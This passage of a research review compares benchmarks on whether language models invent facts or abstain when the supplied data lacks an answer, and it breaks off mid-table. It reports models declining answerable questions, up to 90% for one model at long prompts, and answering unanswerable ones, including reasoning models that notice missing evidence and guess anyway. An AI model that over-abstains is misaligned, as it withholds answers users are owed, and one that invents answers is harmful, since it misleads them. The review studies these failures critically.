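Eliav's benchmark, VeyraBench, uses the Book of Veyra, a fictional reference work that a program generated without a language model. The book describes 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures. Every entry in a category has the same set of attributes. A star system, for example, has a star name, a discoverer, a founding year and a diameter. Eliav cut the book to six lengths, from about 2,000 tokens (34 entries) to 512,000.

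At each length there were 20 questions of each of three types:

- Recall questions ask for a fact in the book, such as the name of the star in the Flasb system.
- False-premise questions state a wrong value and ask the model to confirm it: "The star of Flasb is 500 thousand kilometers wide. Is that right?" The book gives 412 thousand.
- Traps ask for a fact that the book does not state about one of its entries.

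Each model answered every question three times in each of four data formats. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were tested at all six lengths. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, were tested only up to 128,000 tokens. Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their models. The smallest model of known size, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, was almost three times the upper limit for a small model.

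This design gives 5,760 answers to traps, and none contained an invention. The paper reports 30,480 scored responses in total, but its counts for each model add up to only 21,840. The models also rarely accepted false premises. Eliav found 19 such answers in the whole dataset and checked each by hand.

The models did increasingly refuse to answer the false-premise questions as the prompt grew:

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
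|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% | 70% | 90% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 6% | 32% | 22% | 58% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 0% | 13% | 36% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15% | – | – |

These refusals are over-abstention, because the correct value is in the book. They also raise a doubt about the zero, because declining counts as the correct response to a trap, so a model that declined everything would appear never to invent. Eliav acknowledges that the score cannot distinguish a model that has checked that a fact is missing from one that declines without checking.

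The other results make blanket refusal an unlikely explanation for the lack of invented answers. At 2,000 tokens, none of the five models invented anything, though four of them refused less than 4% of the false-premise questions and all five answered at least 98% of the recall questions correctly. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku refused 90% of the false-premise questions but still answered 82% to 87% of the recall questions correctly in three of the four formats, so it was evidently not refusing everything. But because there were so many refusals at the longer lengths, the lack of invented answers there is weaker evidence that the models can recognise missing facts.

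The data format affected whether the models found facts. The same entries appeared as plain lines of text, as prose, as a table and in Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. Up to 64,000 tokens, the format made almost no difference. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku answered only 38% of the recall questions correctly from plain lines, against 87% from either prose or a table. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet did best with plain lines, answering 87% correctly, against 82% from a table and 67% from either Markdown or prose. About three-quarters of its wrong answers from Markdown at that length were statements that the information was insufficient.

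No format was best for every model, and a table used 37% more tokens than plain lines. The invention rate was zero in all four formats, so the experiment provides no evidence that reformatting a dataset prevents invention.

### How low a rate does zero imply?

A count of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose a model invents an answer to a trap with probability *p*. The probability that it gives *n* independent answers without a single invention is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%:

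(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. For 5,760 independent answers, the bound is 3/5,760, or about 0.05%.

The answers in VeyraBench were not independent. It had 120 different traps, 20 at each of six lengths, and each model that faced a trap answered it 12 times (three repeats in four formats). If a model always responds to a given trap in the same way, the repeats add no information, so the effective *n* is 120 and the bound rises to 2.5%.

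The bound is even looser for a single model. Qwen 27B gave 960 answers to 80 different traps. A standard correction for repeated measurements divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per trap (12 in this case) and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same trap.

| Correlation between repeats | Effective number of answers | Upper bound on the invention rate |
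|---|---|---|
| 0 | 960 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 80 | 3.7% |

The data cannot show which row is right. When every answer is an abstention, there is no variation from which to estimate the correlation.

In Roig's first RIKER study, GLM 4.5 had an invention rate of 0.0% at 32,000 tokens, which the paper calls "perfect hallucination resistance". The test was too small to support that description. Only about 11 of its 110 questions asked about things the documents do not contain, and eight runs gave about 88 answers to them. If those answers were independent, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be about 3%. If the repeated runs added no information, it would be 24%.

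Later tests with more traps did find inventions. The same paper reports a rate of 2.1% for GLM 4.5 on four sets of 150 questions about missing information, and the larger study found 1.2%. A model with a true invention rate of 2% would get through 11 traps without inventing anything 80% of the time.

Small trap sets can also make a model look worse than it is. Qwen3 Next invented answers to 41% of the traps in the first test, 20% in the test with four sets of 150, and 7% in the larger study.

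### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The gap between RIKER and VeyraBench is too large to be due to chance. Even the loosest bound for Qwen 27B, 3.7%, is far below the 21% that Roig measured for Qwen3 32B. Prompt length does not explain the gap either, since VeyraBench found no inventions with prompts both shorter and longer than those in RIKER. Temperature had too little effect in RIKER to account for it.

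The absence of small models from VeyraBench explains only part of the gap, because even large models in RIKER sometimes invented answers. GLM 4.5 rarely did, but Llama 3.1 405B did so for 27% of the traps. The main possible explanations for the rest of the gap are differences in the models' training and in the traps themselves.

No model is known to have been included in both tests. Roig tested only open-weight models available by the end of 2025. Eliav tested mostly commercial models, some released in 2026, and the paper does not give the versions of the two Qwen models. Developers may have trained the newer models to abstain more often. The improvement between the two releases of Qwen3 4B makes this plausible.

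The traps also differ in at least four ways:

- Some RIKER traps ask about people or companies that appear nowhere in the documents. VeyraBench traps always ask about an entry that is in the book.
- A RIKER trap may have a tempting wrong answer nearby. A lease without a pet deposit can sit next to one that has a deposit, and a model may report the wrong one. In VeyraBench, everything in a category has the same attributes, so a fact missing from one entry is probably missing from all similar entries.
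- RIKER questions come with instructions on format, such as "Reply with only the number". If a trap carries that instruction, the model has to disobey it to give the correct answer, "Unknown".
- RIKER counts any wrong response to a trap as an invention. An unusually worded refusal could therefore raise the rate if the scoring program did not recognise it.

Neither paper prints its full prompts, so it is unclear whether either benchmark's prompts included an instruction to say when information was missing. A difference in that instruction could matter as much as any of the other four differences.

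RIKER's results suggest that the choice of questions matters. Between the test with four sets of 150 questions and the larger study, the rate for DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 17% to 6%, while the rate for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 39% to 50%. Both tests used prompts of about 32,000 tokens. (The first paper also gives the length as 128,000, but its token totals imply about 27,500 per question.) The most obvious change was a new set of questions from the same kind of generator, though the temperatures also differed, and the software that ran the models may have too.

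A third study suggests that newer training has not removed the problem in small models. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, including two from the recent Qwen3.5 family. For each question, they compared the logits of the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of an abstention, such as "Unanswerable". The option with the higher logit matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

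On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Qwen3.5 9B had the lowest rate, at 11%, and Gemma 3 4B had the highest, at 41%. These figures reflect more than invention from supplied data. One of the three question sets supplied no text and asked questions with no definite answer. The other two supplied either a passage with a question written to look answerable or a set of documents with a necessary one removed. Both designs can leave a tempting wrong answer in the text, as some RIKER traps do.

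The models' logits often contained some sign that a question was unanswerable. The difference between the two logits separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to typically about 5% of each network's components. Components in the earlier layers pushed the model towards answering, and later ones pushed it towards abstaining, but often too weakly to change the outcome.

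Whether a trap question has a tempting wrong answer could therefore explain much of the disagreement, but no one has given both sets of traps to the same models. VeyraBench included no small models, so its rate of zero does not contradict the 25% to 78% that Roig found for them. But Roig's rates may be specific to RIKER's questions, and a small model could do much better on a simple list that lacks a whole category of information.

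## The same question with and without the evidence

A low invention rate shows little unless the same model also answers questions when the dataset contains the answer. RIKER and VeyraBench therefore mix answerable questions with unanswerable ones. But the answerable and unanswerable sets contain different questions, and one set may be harder than the other.

In a stricter test, a researcher asks the same question with and without the evidence. For the six shops, the researcher could ask how many visitors Mill had, first with the full list and then with Mill's figure deleted. The correct responses are "60 thousand" and "the list does not include Mill's figure".

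### Sorting questions by sufficiency

An earlier approach kept the questions separate and sorted them by whether the supplied text could answer them. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer without links from outside the text. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient to say where Bob was born.

They labelled 115 questions by hand, of which 63 came with sufficient text and 52 did not. Gemma 2 27B, which is not a small model, gave these responses:

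| Supplied text | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 71.4% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| Insufficient | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Joren and colleagues allowed models to use their own knowledge, so they did not count the 9.6% as errors. Those answers are also ungrounded if a model is told to use only the supplied text. By that standard, Gemma answered 44% of the questions with insufficient text when it should have declined.

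*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports a more dramatic result from the same research. Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no text and 66.1% when given insufficient text. But the first figure appears to cover all the questions in a set, and the second only those whose text was insufficient. Those questions may have been harder to begin with, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the text.

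Mistral 7B, the one small model in the study, was often wrong both with and without the text. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, it was wrong 63.6% of the time without the text and 59.4% with it. Its abstentions fell from 29.8% to 11.8% when it had the text.

### How PFaithBench builds its pairs

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, removed the difference between questions by pairing the texts. Their benchmark, PFaithBench, has 3,344 questions, each with one text that contains the answer and a near-copy that does not. It has four parts:

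- 1,000 questions require facts from several passages. In the insufficient version, an irrelevant passage replaces one of the necessary ones.
- 762 questions require a single passage. Qwen3 32B rewrote the passage to remove the answer and left the rest largely unchanged.
- 791 questions use passages that state real facts, with the answer removed in the same way.
- The last 791 pairs use the same kind of passage with a false fact in it, such as that the singer Camila Cabello's native language is Catalan.

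Two postgraduate students checked the rewritten passages and rejected the 20% to 25% that still gave the answer away or were otherwise unsuitable. In one pair that passed, the question is when Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The sufficient passage mentions "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852", and the insufficient one omits "in Massachusetts in 1852". Both cite the same four court cases with their dates, so the insufficient passage still contains several years that a model could wrongly give as the answer.

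The prompt told every model to answer only from the supplied text, not to guess, and to write "I don't know" if the text was insufficient. A judge model then labelled each response as correct, wrong or an abstention.

### Scoring the two responses together

Let *y*⁺ be the response to the sufficient text and *y*⁻ the response to the insufficient one. Each is correct (C), wrong (W) or an abstention (IDK). PFaithBench defines five rates:

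- Over-answering = P(*y*⁻ is C or W)
- Over-abstention = P(*y*⁺ is IDK)
- Leakage = P(*y*⁻ is C)
- Decision accuracy = P(*y*⁺ is C or W, and *y*⁻ is IDK)
- Strict accuracy = P(*y*⁺ is C, and *y*⁻ is IDK)

The last two are pairwise: a model earns credit for a question only if it gets both halves right. Three imaginary models show the effect on the question about Mill, if each behaves the same way on every other question:

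| Model | Full list | Figure deleted | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always answers | "60 thousand" | "55 thousand" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Follows the evidence | "60 thousand" | "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A model that always declines never invents anything, but it fails every pair because it declines even when the evidence is supplied. In practice, when Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained models only on examples of abstention, strict accuracy fell to zero.

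A model can also score some points without reading the text. If it declines at random with probability *d*, the probability that it answers the first half of a pair and declines the second is (1 − *d*) × *d*, which reaches its maximum of 25% when *d* is one half. A decision accuracy of around 25% therefore does not show that a model is checking the evidence.

### Size and the two kinds of error

PFaithBench counts 39 models, but 12 of them appear twice, with and without a reasoning mode, so there are 27 distinct ones. These are results for some of them without reasoning mode, averaged over the four parts:

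| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48% | 11% | 27% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48% | 11% | 26% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27% | 19% | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18% | 27% | 51% |
| Qwen3 14B | 26% | 12% | 55% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% | 8% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23% | 32% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 9% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 10% | 50% |
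| Gemma 2 2B | 37% | 16% | 28% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51% | 4% | 36% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34% | 6% | 49% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12% | 48% | 32% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 17% | 18% | 56% |

Over-answering has no simple relation to size. Among the Qwen3 models, it falls from 48% at 0.6 billion parameters to 18% at 8 billion, then rises to 34% at 32 billion. This is partly because the models differ in how readily they answer at all: over-abstention rises from 11% to 27%, then falls to 8% across the same sizes. Among all 27 models without reasoning mode, the median over-answering rate is 35% for the 17 small models and 30% for the 10 larger ones.

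Strict accuracy separates the two groups much better, with a median of 36% for small models and 53% for larger ones. Every larger model scores between 47% and 58%, and only three small ones reach that range: Qwen3 8B, Qwen3.5 4B and Qwen3.5 9B. Zhang, Peng and colleagues conclude that pairwise performance does not clearly improve with size, but they compared family averages, and a weak family of large models can score below a strong family of small ones. Within families, the larger models usually do better.

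The invention rate isn't enough to judge a model by. Olmo 3 7B has the lowest rate of over-answering of all 39 entries, at 12%, but declines almost half the questions it could have answered. Gemma 2 9B over-answers 51% of the time and over-abstains only 4%. A test made up only of questions without the evidence would have put Olmo far ahead, but their strict accuracies are nearly the same, at 32% for Olmo and 36% for Gemma.

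The evidence has little effect on whether Llama 3.2 1B answers. It answers 61% of the questions when the text is sufficient and 49% when it is not. Its decision accuracy is 23%, slightly below the best score a model could expect from declining at random. The published rates imply that it declined with the evidence and answered without it in about 11% of pairs, compared with under 3% for Qwen3 8B.

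Small models also fail pairs by answering incorrectly when the evidence is present. Gemma 2 2B made the right decision to answer or abstain in 50% of pairs but gave the correct answer in only 28%. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 58% and 51%.

Over-answering was the more common error in 34 of the 39 entries (the paper says 35). Four of the five exceptions are small models: Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Phi-3 mini.

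### Reasoning mode

Some models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and Qwen models let the user turn this on or off. Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested 12 Qwen models both ways:

| Model | Over-answering, off | Over-answering, on | Strict accuracy, off | Strict accuracy, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48% | 84% | 27% | 11% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48% | 85% | 26% | 11% |
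| Qwen3 4B | 27% | 42% | 45% | 44% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18% | 41% | 51% | 45% |
| Qwen3 14B | 26% | 49% | 55% | 40% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% | 56% | 52% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 35% | 62% | 35% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 43% | 42% | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 35% | 58% | 48% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32% | 17% | 53% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30% | 54% | 54% | 35% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28% | 57% | 55% | 34% |

Reasoning mode increased over-answering in ten of the twelve models, often by more than 20 percentage points. For most of them, this outweighed any effect of size. For example, Qwen3 32B with reasoning mode over-answered more than Qwen3 0.6B without it.

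The extra reasoning did help when the text was sufficient. Qwen3 0.6B's share of correct answers rose from 55% to 69%, and Qwen3 8B's from 64% to 76%, so a test with only answerable questions would have shown an improvement. Even with the mode off, the prompt told the models to reason step by step if the text was sufficient, so the comparison is not between reasoning and no reasoning.

Qwen3.5 9B is the exception. Its over-answering fell to 17% with reasoning mode, and its strict accuracy of 64% is the best of all 39 entries, including the 70B models. Its size does not explain this, since both the 4B and 27B models in the same family got much worse.

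Other research supports the general pattern. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning interventions made answers more accurate but abstention worse, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds a similar gap between reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often show signs of recognising that a question is unanswerable and then answer it anyway, so the problem is not always a failure to notice what is missing.

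Zhang, Peng and colleagues suggest that training is responsible, because developers often reward a correct final answer and treat abstention as an error. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive to guess. This explanation would account for a model that reasons its way to a guess, but PFaithBench does not test it.

### Answers from memory

Every model leaked to some extent, answering some questions correctly even after the evidence was removed. Within most families, larger models leaked more often, as expected if small models have fewer facts to leak.

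Average leakage, meaning correct answers given without the evidence, ranged from 5.8% of questions for the Olmo family to 14.7% for Llama. In every family, most over-answers were wrong. Llama models over-answered 36.4% of the questions, and about 60% of those answers were wrong. The share was 76% for Gemma and 85% for Qwen3.5 with reasoning mode.

Reasoning mode mostly added wrong answers. In the Qwen3 family it raised over-answering by 26 percentage points and leakage by only 4. In the Qwen3.5 family it raised over-answering by 11 points while leakage fell by 2.

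The measure can both overstate and understate leakage. It misses most leakage in the counterfactual part of the benchmark, where the reference answer is false. With the sentence about Catalan deleted, Llama 3.3 70B said that Camila Cabello's native language was Spanish. The paper presents this as typical leakage, but its formula counts the response as wrong rather than as leakage, because the reference answer is Catalan. By this measure, one model that had learned to answer nearly everything leaked on 30% of the questions about real facts and 2% of the counterfactual ones. If the counterfactual part adds almost nothing to Llama's average, its leakage on the other three parts is closer to 20%.

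On the other hand, a correct answer does not have to come from memory of the fact. Llama inferred "Spanish" from Cabello's birth in Havana, which was still in the passage. Joren and colleagues rule out this kind of inference in the case of Bob's mother, though many users would accept Llama's. A model can also be right by luck, particularly when a question names two candidates and asks which came first.

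### When part of the evidence remains

The RIKER and VeyraBench results do not show whether a tempting wrong answer in the data makes models invent more. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, tested something close to this by keeping the question the same and editing the information about it on a page. For example, they asked which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The correct answer was "familial hyperlipidemia", and the model chose from five diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell".

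For 130 such questions, they edited the page in two ways. One version replaced the name of the disease with its broader family, such as "hyperlipidemia", and the other deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. Neither version contained the exact answer, but three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters abstained 17.4 percentage points less often when the page named the family than when the sentences were deleted.

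A list of shops could have the same effect. If it gives only a combined total of 170 thousand visitors for Harbour and Station, it doesn't contain the answer to a question about Harbour alone, but the model could still base an answer on the total.

Rayeed and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, on different questions for each kind of page:

| Model | Family named: abstained | Family named: wrong | Neither named: abstained | Neither named: wrong |
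|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 10% | 56% | 21% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 18% | 84% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59% | 17% | 86% | 3% |

The smallest model answered most questions regardless of what was on the page. Increasing model size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters made a large difference, but going up to 14 billion changed almost nothing further. However, the list of options probably encouraged guessing. When models had to write their own answers to 120 of the questions, none produced the exact disease if the page gave only its family.

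*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) offers a possible reason why partial evidence misleads. On questions that need a chain of three paragraphs, a confidence score taken from the model's logits rose as each paragraph was added. It reached 0.71 with the first two paragraphs, though the model succeeded only 6% of the time without the third.

Small models can abstain very reliably when almost all the evidence is gone. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave five passages on related subjects, none containing the answer, to three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. When told to abstain if the text was insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. Two of them, Phi-4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, over-answered 28% and 49% of the time, respectively, in PFaithBench.

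A likely reason for the gap is that PFaithBench removes only the deciding fact and leaves the rest of the passage in place. Unlike PFaithBench, Setiawan required the model to mark each response as "answer" or "abstain", which may also have helped.

Setiawan then altered a passage to support a wrong answer, and the models answered 41.6% of the questions even when told to abstain if necessary. Setiawan counts all of these answers as failures, but 63% of them repeated the planted name, which is the grounded answer when a model is told to use only the supplied data.

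Longer records are more likely to contain something that almost fits a question's unsupported assumption. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on patient histories averaging 35,000 tokens. Some questions assumed something that the history did not support, and the question writers based these on hospital stays that almost fitted. Given the full history, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and GLM-4 9B on average answered 57% of the answerable questions correctly, but rejected the unsupported assumption in only 14% of the others. (A fourth model, Mistral 7B, failed to return a valid response to most questions.) When the three models were given selected extracts of up to 7,000 tokens instead, the averages rose to 62% and 25%. These results are not paired, because the answerable and unsupported questions were different.

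### Can small models use a passage that contains the answer?

The other half of the test is whether a small model answers correctly when it has the evidence. In Pandey's results, a 7-billion-parameter model given a passage correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had failed without one, which suggests that it usually doesn't. Other studies have found much higher rates, and the difference seems to come largely from how Pandey chose the passages and scored the answers.

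Pandey first asked each model 1,000 questions from two public collections without any supporting text, to separate the questions the model could answer from those it could not. The models then answered again with a passage containing the expected answer. Four of the five models were compressed to 4 bits per parameter.

Adding passages made the models miss questions they had answered correctly without them. Qwen2.5 7B kept 58% of its correct answers when it received a passage containing the answer, and the 1.5B model kept 43%. With passages from an ordinary search engine, those figures fell to 49% and 36%.

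Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. Pandey gave Qwen2.5 3B passages from an ordinary search and tried three prompts on 200 questions:

| Prompt | All questions | Answer in the passages | Answer not in the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer based on the context | 12.0% | 27.1% | 3.8% |
| Use the context only if it helps | 12.5% | 28.6% | 3.8% |
| Passages labelled as reference material, no instruction | 9.0% | 18.6% | 3.8% |
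| No passages | 19.5% | 37.1% | 10.0% |

The percentages imply that only 70 of the 200 questions had the answer in the passages, so the results for the first two prompts differ by a single question. None of these prompts told the model to abstain when the text was insufficient. For a "use only these data" task, the fall from 10.0% to 3.8% in the last column is not a fault, because the model should not have answered those questions from memory.

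Exact-match scoring explains some of the failures. It rejected "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" because the expected answer was just "Canberra". A model that answers briefly without a passage but writes a full sentence with one will appear to have lost its knowledge. But most of the failures remain under more lenient scoring, so they must have other causes.

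Compression is probably not the main explanation. Llama 3.1 8B ran without 4-bit compression and also did worse with passages from a search than without them, falling from 24.0% to between 16.5% and 17.5%. Setiawan's models were compressed to 4 bits, yet they did far better on questions from the same two collections. With passages that the collections' creators had marked as containing the answer, 56.9% of the answers they gave were exact matches, compared with about 23% for Qwen2.5 7B on Pandey's known and unknown questions combined. The two percentages are not quite comparable, since Setiawan's leaves out abstentions.

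The choice of passages is the more serious weakness, because a passage can contain the words of the answer without answering the question. Pandey searched about 2% of English Wikipedia and found a matching passage for 756 of the 1,000 questions, but a sample that small is unlikely to include the right article for three-quarters of them. Joren and colleagues hand-labelled a set of examples that they designed to be challenging, and 13% of the texts containing the expected answer did not have enough information to answer the question.

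Some of the failures Pandey recorded may therefore have been correct behaviour. About 24% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures were refusals. In one example, the 3-billion-parameter model's response was that the context did not show who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*. That response was right if the passage mentioned Andrew Lloyd Webber but not the musical. Other failures were plainly wrong, such as the statement that the Jutland Peninsula is "a large body of water".

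Results are better on PFaithBench, where the passages do answer the question and the judge model accepts different wording. Qwen3 0.6B answered 60% of the single-passage questions correctly, and Qwen3 8B answered 79%. In RIKER, small Qwen3 models also found at least 80% of the facts in much longer prompts. But Llama 3.2 1B answered only 22% of PFaithBench's single-passage questions correctly when the passage contained the answer, and gave an answer to 53% of them when the passage did not.

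## Reports written from tables and records

When a user asks how many visitors Mill had, the answer is one number that anyone can check against one row of the list. When the user asks for a short report on the six shops, the model has to choose which facts to mention and how to connect them. It can add an average spend or a growth trend without being asked for either. There is also no reason to abstain, because the data always support some kind of report. Researchers therefore count the unsupported statements in each text, or the share of texts that contain at least one.

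Many of these studies count "incorrect" statements (intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the data) separately from "not checkable" ones (extrinsic hallucinations, which the data neither confirm nor refute). Most inventions are not checkable, but an invented trend usually counts as incorrect, as does a misread figure or a wrong sum.

### Early tests of data-to-text

In *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, Axelsson and Skantze (2023) gave GPT-3.5 sets of seven linked facts about a person, taken from the public database Wikidata. For each of their 70 sets, they also made a counterfactual version, which swapped in other real people, places and dates, and a fictional version, which used made-up ones.

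GPT-3.5 added unsupported information to 12 of the 70 texts based on real facts, 10 of the counterfactual texts and 9 of the fictional ones. These differences could easily be due to chance. The model repeatedly added that the person was "survived by" a spouse, child or parent. This happened in all three versions, so the phrase probably came from the usual wording of biographies rather than from anything the model had learned about the person.

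Crowdworkers checking whether each fact was in the text agreed with one another barely more often than chance would predict, so Axelsson and Skantze did the checking themselves. The study tested only GPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI has not published, so it provides no evidence about the effect of model size.

*A Comparative Analysis of Conversational Large Language Models in Knowledge-Based Text Generation* (2024) compared GPT-3.5 with the open models LLaMA and Vicuna. Two researchers examined 150 texts chosen for having the lowest automatic scores. The basic LLaMA model had the most problems overall and GPT-3.5 the fewest. Putting worked examples in the prompt helped the models write proper sentences from the facts, but invented information, altered numbers and omissions made up a larger share of the remaining problems. Because the sample contained only the lowest-scoring texts, the results cannot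 be used to estimate how often the models invented things overall.

Examples in the prompt can also lead models to invent details. When Kasner and Dušek added a sample record to the prompt, their models put names from the sample into reports on other records, so the researchers tested the models with instructions alone.

Their test used newly collected data to reduce the chance that the models had seen it in training. It had five tasks: writing a forecast from weather data, describing a phone, summarising an ice hockey game, captioning a series of health statistics, and describing a person, place or thing from a few Wikidata facts. Each model wrote 100 texts per task. Crowdworkers and GPT-4 separately marked the errors in these texts. The table gives the share of texts with at least one error of each type, first according to the crowdworkers and then GPT-4.

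| Model | Incorrect | Not checkable | Misleading | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% / 80% | 57% / 45% | 17% / 9% | 86% / 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% / 80% | 50% / 32% | 21% / 17% | 81% / 93% |
| Zephyr 7B | 47% / 78% | 42% / 25% | 16% / 21% | 76% / 89% |
| GPT-3.5 | 38% / 65% | 29% / 20% | 13% / 16% | 61% / 76% |

Between 25% and 57% of the texts from the three small models contained a statement that the data could not confirm. The range is wide because the crowdworkers and GPT-4 often marked different words as errors. Each marked about a fifth of all words, but only 6% of words were marked by both.

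The type and number of errors depended on the task. In the Wikidata descriptions, the models averaged 1.01 uncheckable statements and 0.11 contradictions per text. Kasner and Dušek suggest that models tend to add information when the input is simple. Weather forecasts, which had the most complex input, averaged more than eight errors per text.

The models also guessed when details were missing from the data. If a record gave a wind speed without a unit, they picked one, and could report metres per second as kilometres per hour. Kasner and Dušek added the missing units before the main test. Similarly, if the list of shops omitted "in thousands", a model could report that Harbour had 90 visitors in a year instead of 90,000.

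### Newer models on the same tasks

Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent repeated the five tasks with newer models in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*. The judge model GPT-5.1 counted the errors. These are the averages per text for models that had no extra training for the tasks:

| Model | Incorrect | Not checkable | Misleading | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
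| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.54 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.68 |

Size had a much stronger effect on contradictions than on uncheckable statements. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, contradictions fell by two-thirds and uncheckable statements by one-third. GPT-4.1 rarely contradicted the data but made more uncheckable statements than Qwen3 8B. (Its published figures are inconsistent, because its averages on the five tasks imply 0.57 errors per text, not 0.68. Even if the whole difference lay in the uncheckable statements, GPT-4.1 would make about as many as Qwen3 32B.)

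Counting errors per text makes the larger models look slightly worse than they are, because they wrote more. Per 100 tokens, uncheckable statements fell by almost half from Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3 32B, and contradictions fell by about three-quarters.

The Wikidata descriptions show the difference between the two error types most clearly, because they involve hardly any calculation and the facts fit in a few lines. According to GPT-5.1, 16% of the texts by Qwen3 1.7B contradicted the data, compared with 1% for the 8B model and 4% for the 32B model. Uncheckable statements appeared in 31%, 19% and 29% of the texts, respectively. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put these shares at 20%, 18% and 24%. With 100 texts per model, the differences in uncheckable statements could easily be due to chance. On this task, the larger Qwen3 models contradicted the data less often, but there is little sign that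 they added fewer uncheckable statements.

Both human and model judges agree less about uncheckable statements than about contradictions. In one sample of 48 weather forecasts, GPT-5.1 marked 20 uncheckable passages and Gemini marked 1. When three researchers annotated a sample of texts, they agreed well on which systems made the most factual errors but only moderately on which made the most uncheckable statements. So the weak effect of model size on uncheckable statements is less certain than its strong effect on contradictions.

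None of the five tasks used company accounts or other financial tables, so the results don't show how well small models handle them. Small models may have more trouble with these tables than with phone specifications, because a sentence about a financial table often combines several cells, for example to give a margin or a growth rate.

### Nine models told to use only the given facts

Kochelka and colleagues set a narrower task with a stricter prompt. The models had to express every fact in one or two sentences, preserve all numbers and dates, and add nothing. They did not have to select or summarise anything, so they had fewer opportunities to invent content than they would in writing a report.

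The facts came from questions that native speakers wrote about Czech and Slovak people, places and events. Kochelka and colleagues chose local facts because models are less likely to have memorised them. They produced 1,023 factual sets of one to nine triples. For 912 of these, they also made a counterfactual version by swapping in other entities of the same type, and a fictional version with made-up entities. Each model wrote up all 2,847 sets in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, for a total of 11,388 texts per model and 102,492 across all models.

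The judge model Kimi K3 scored each text for faithfulness from 1 to 5. A text scored 5 if it included every fact and added nothing, and 4 if it had one minor error. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored the same texts as a check.

| Model | Parameters | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion (5 billion active) | 4.96 | 4.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 122 billion (10 billion active) | 4.90 | 4.77 |
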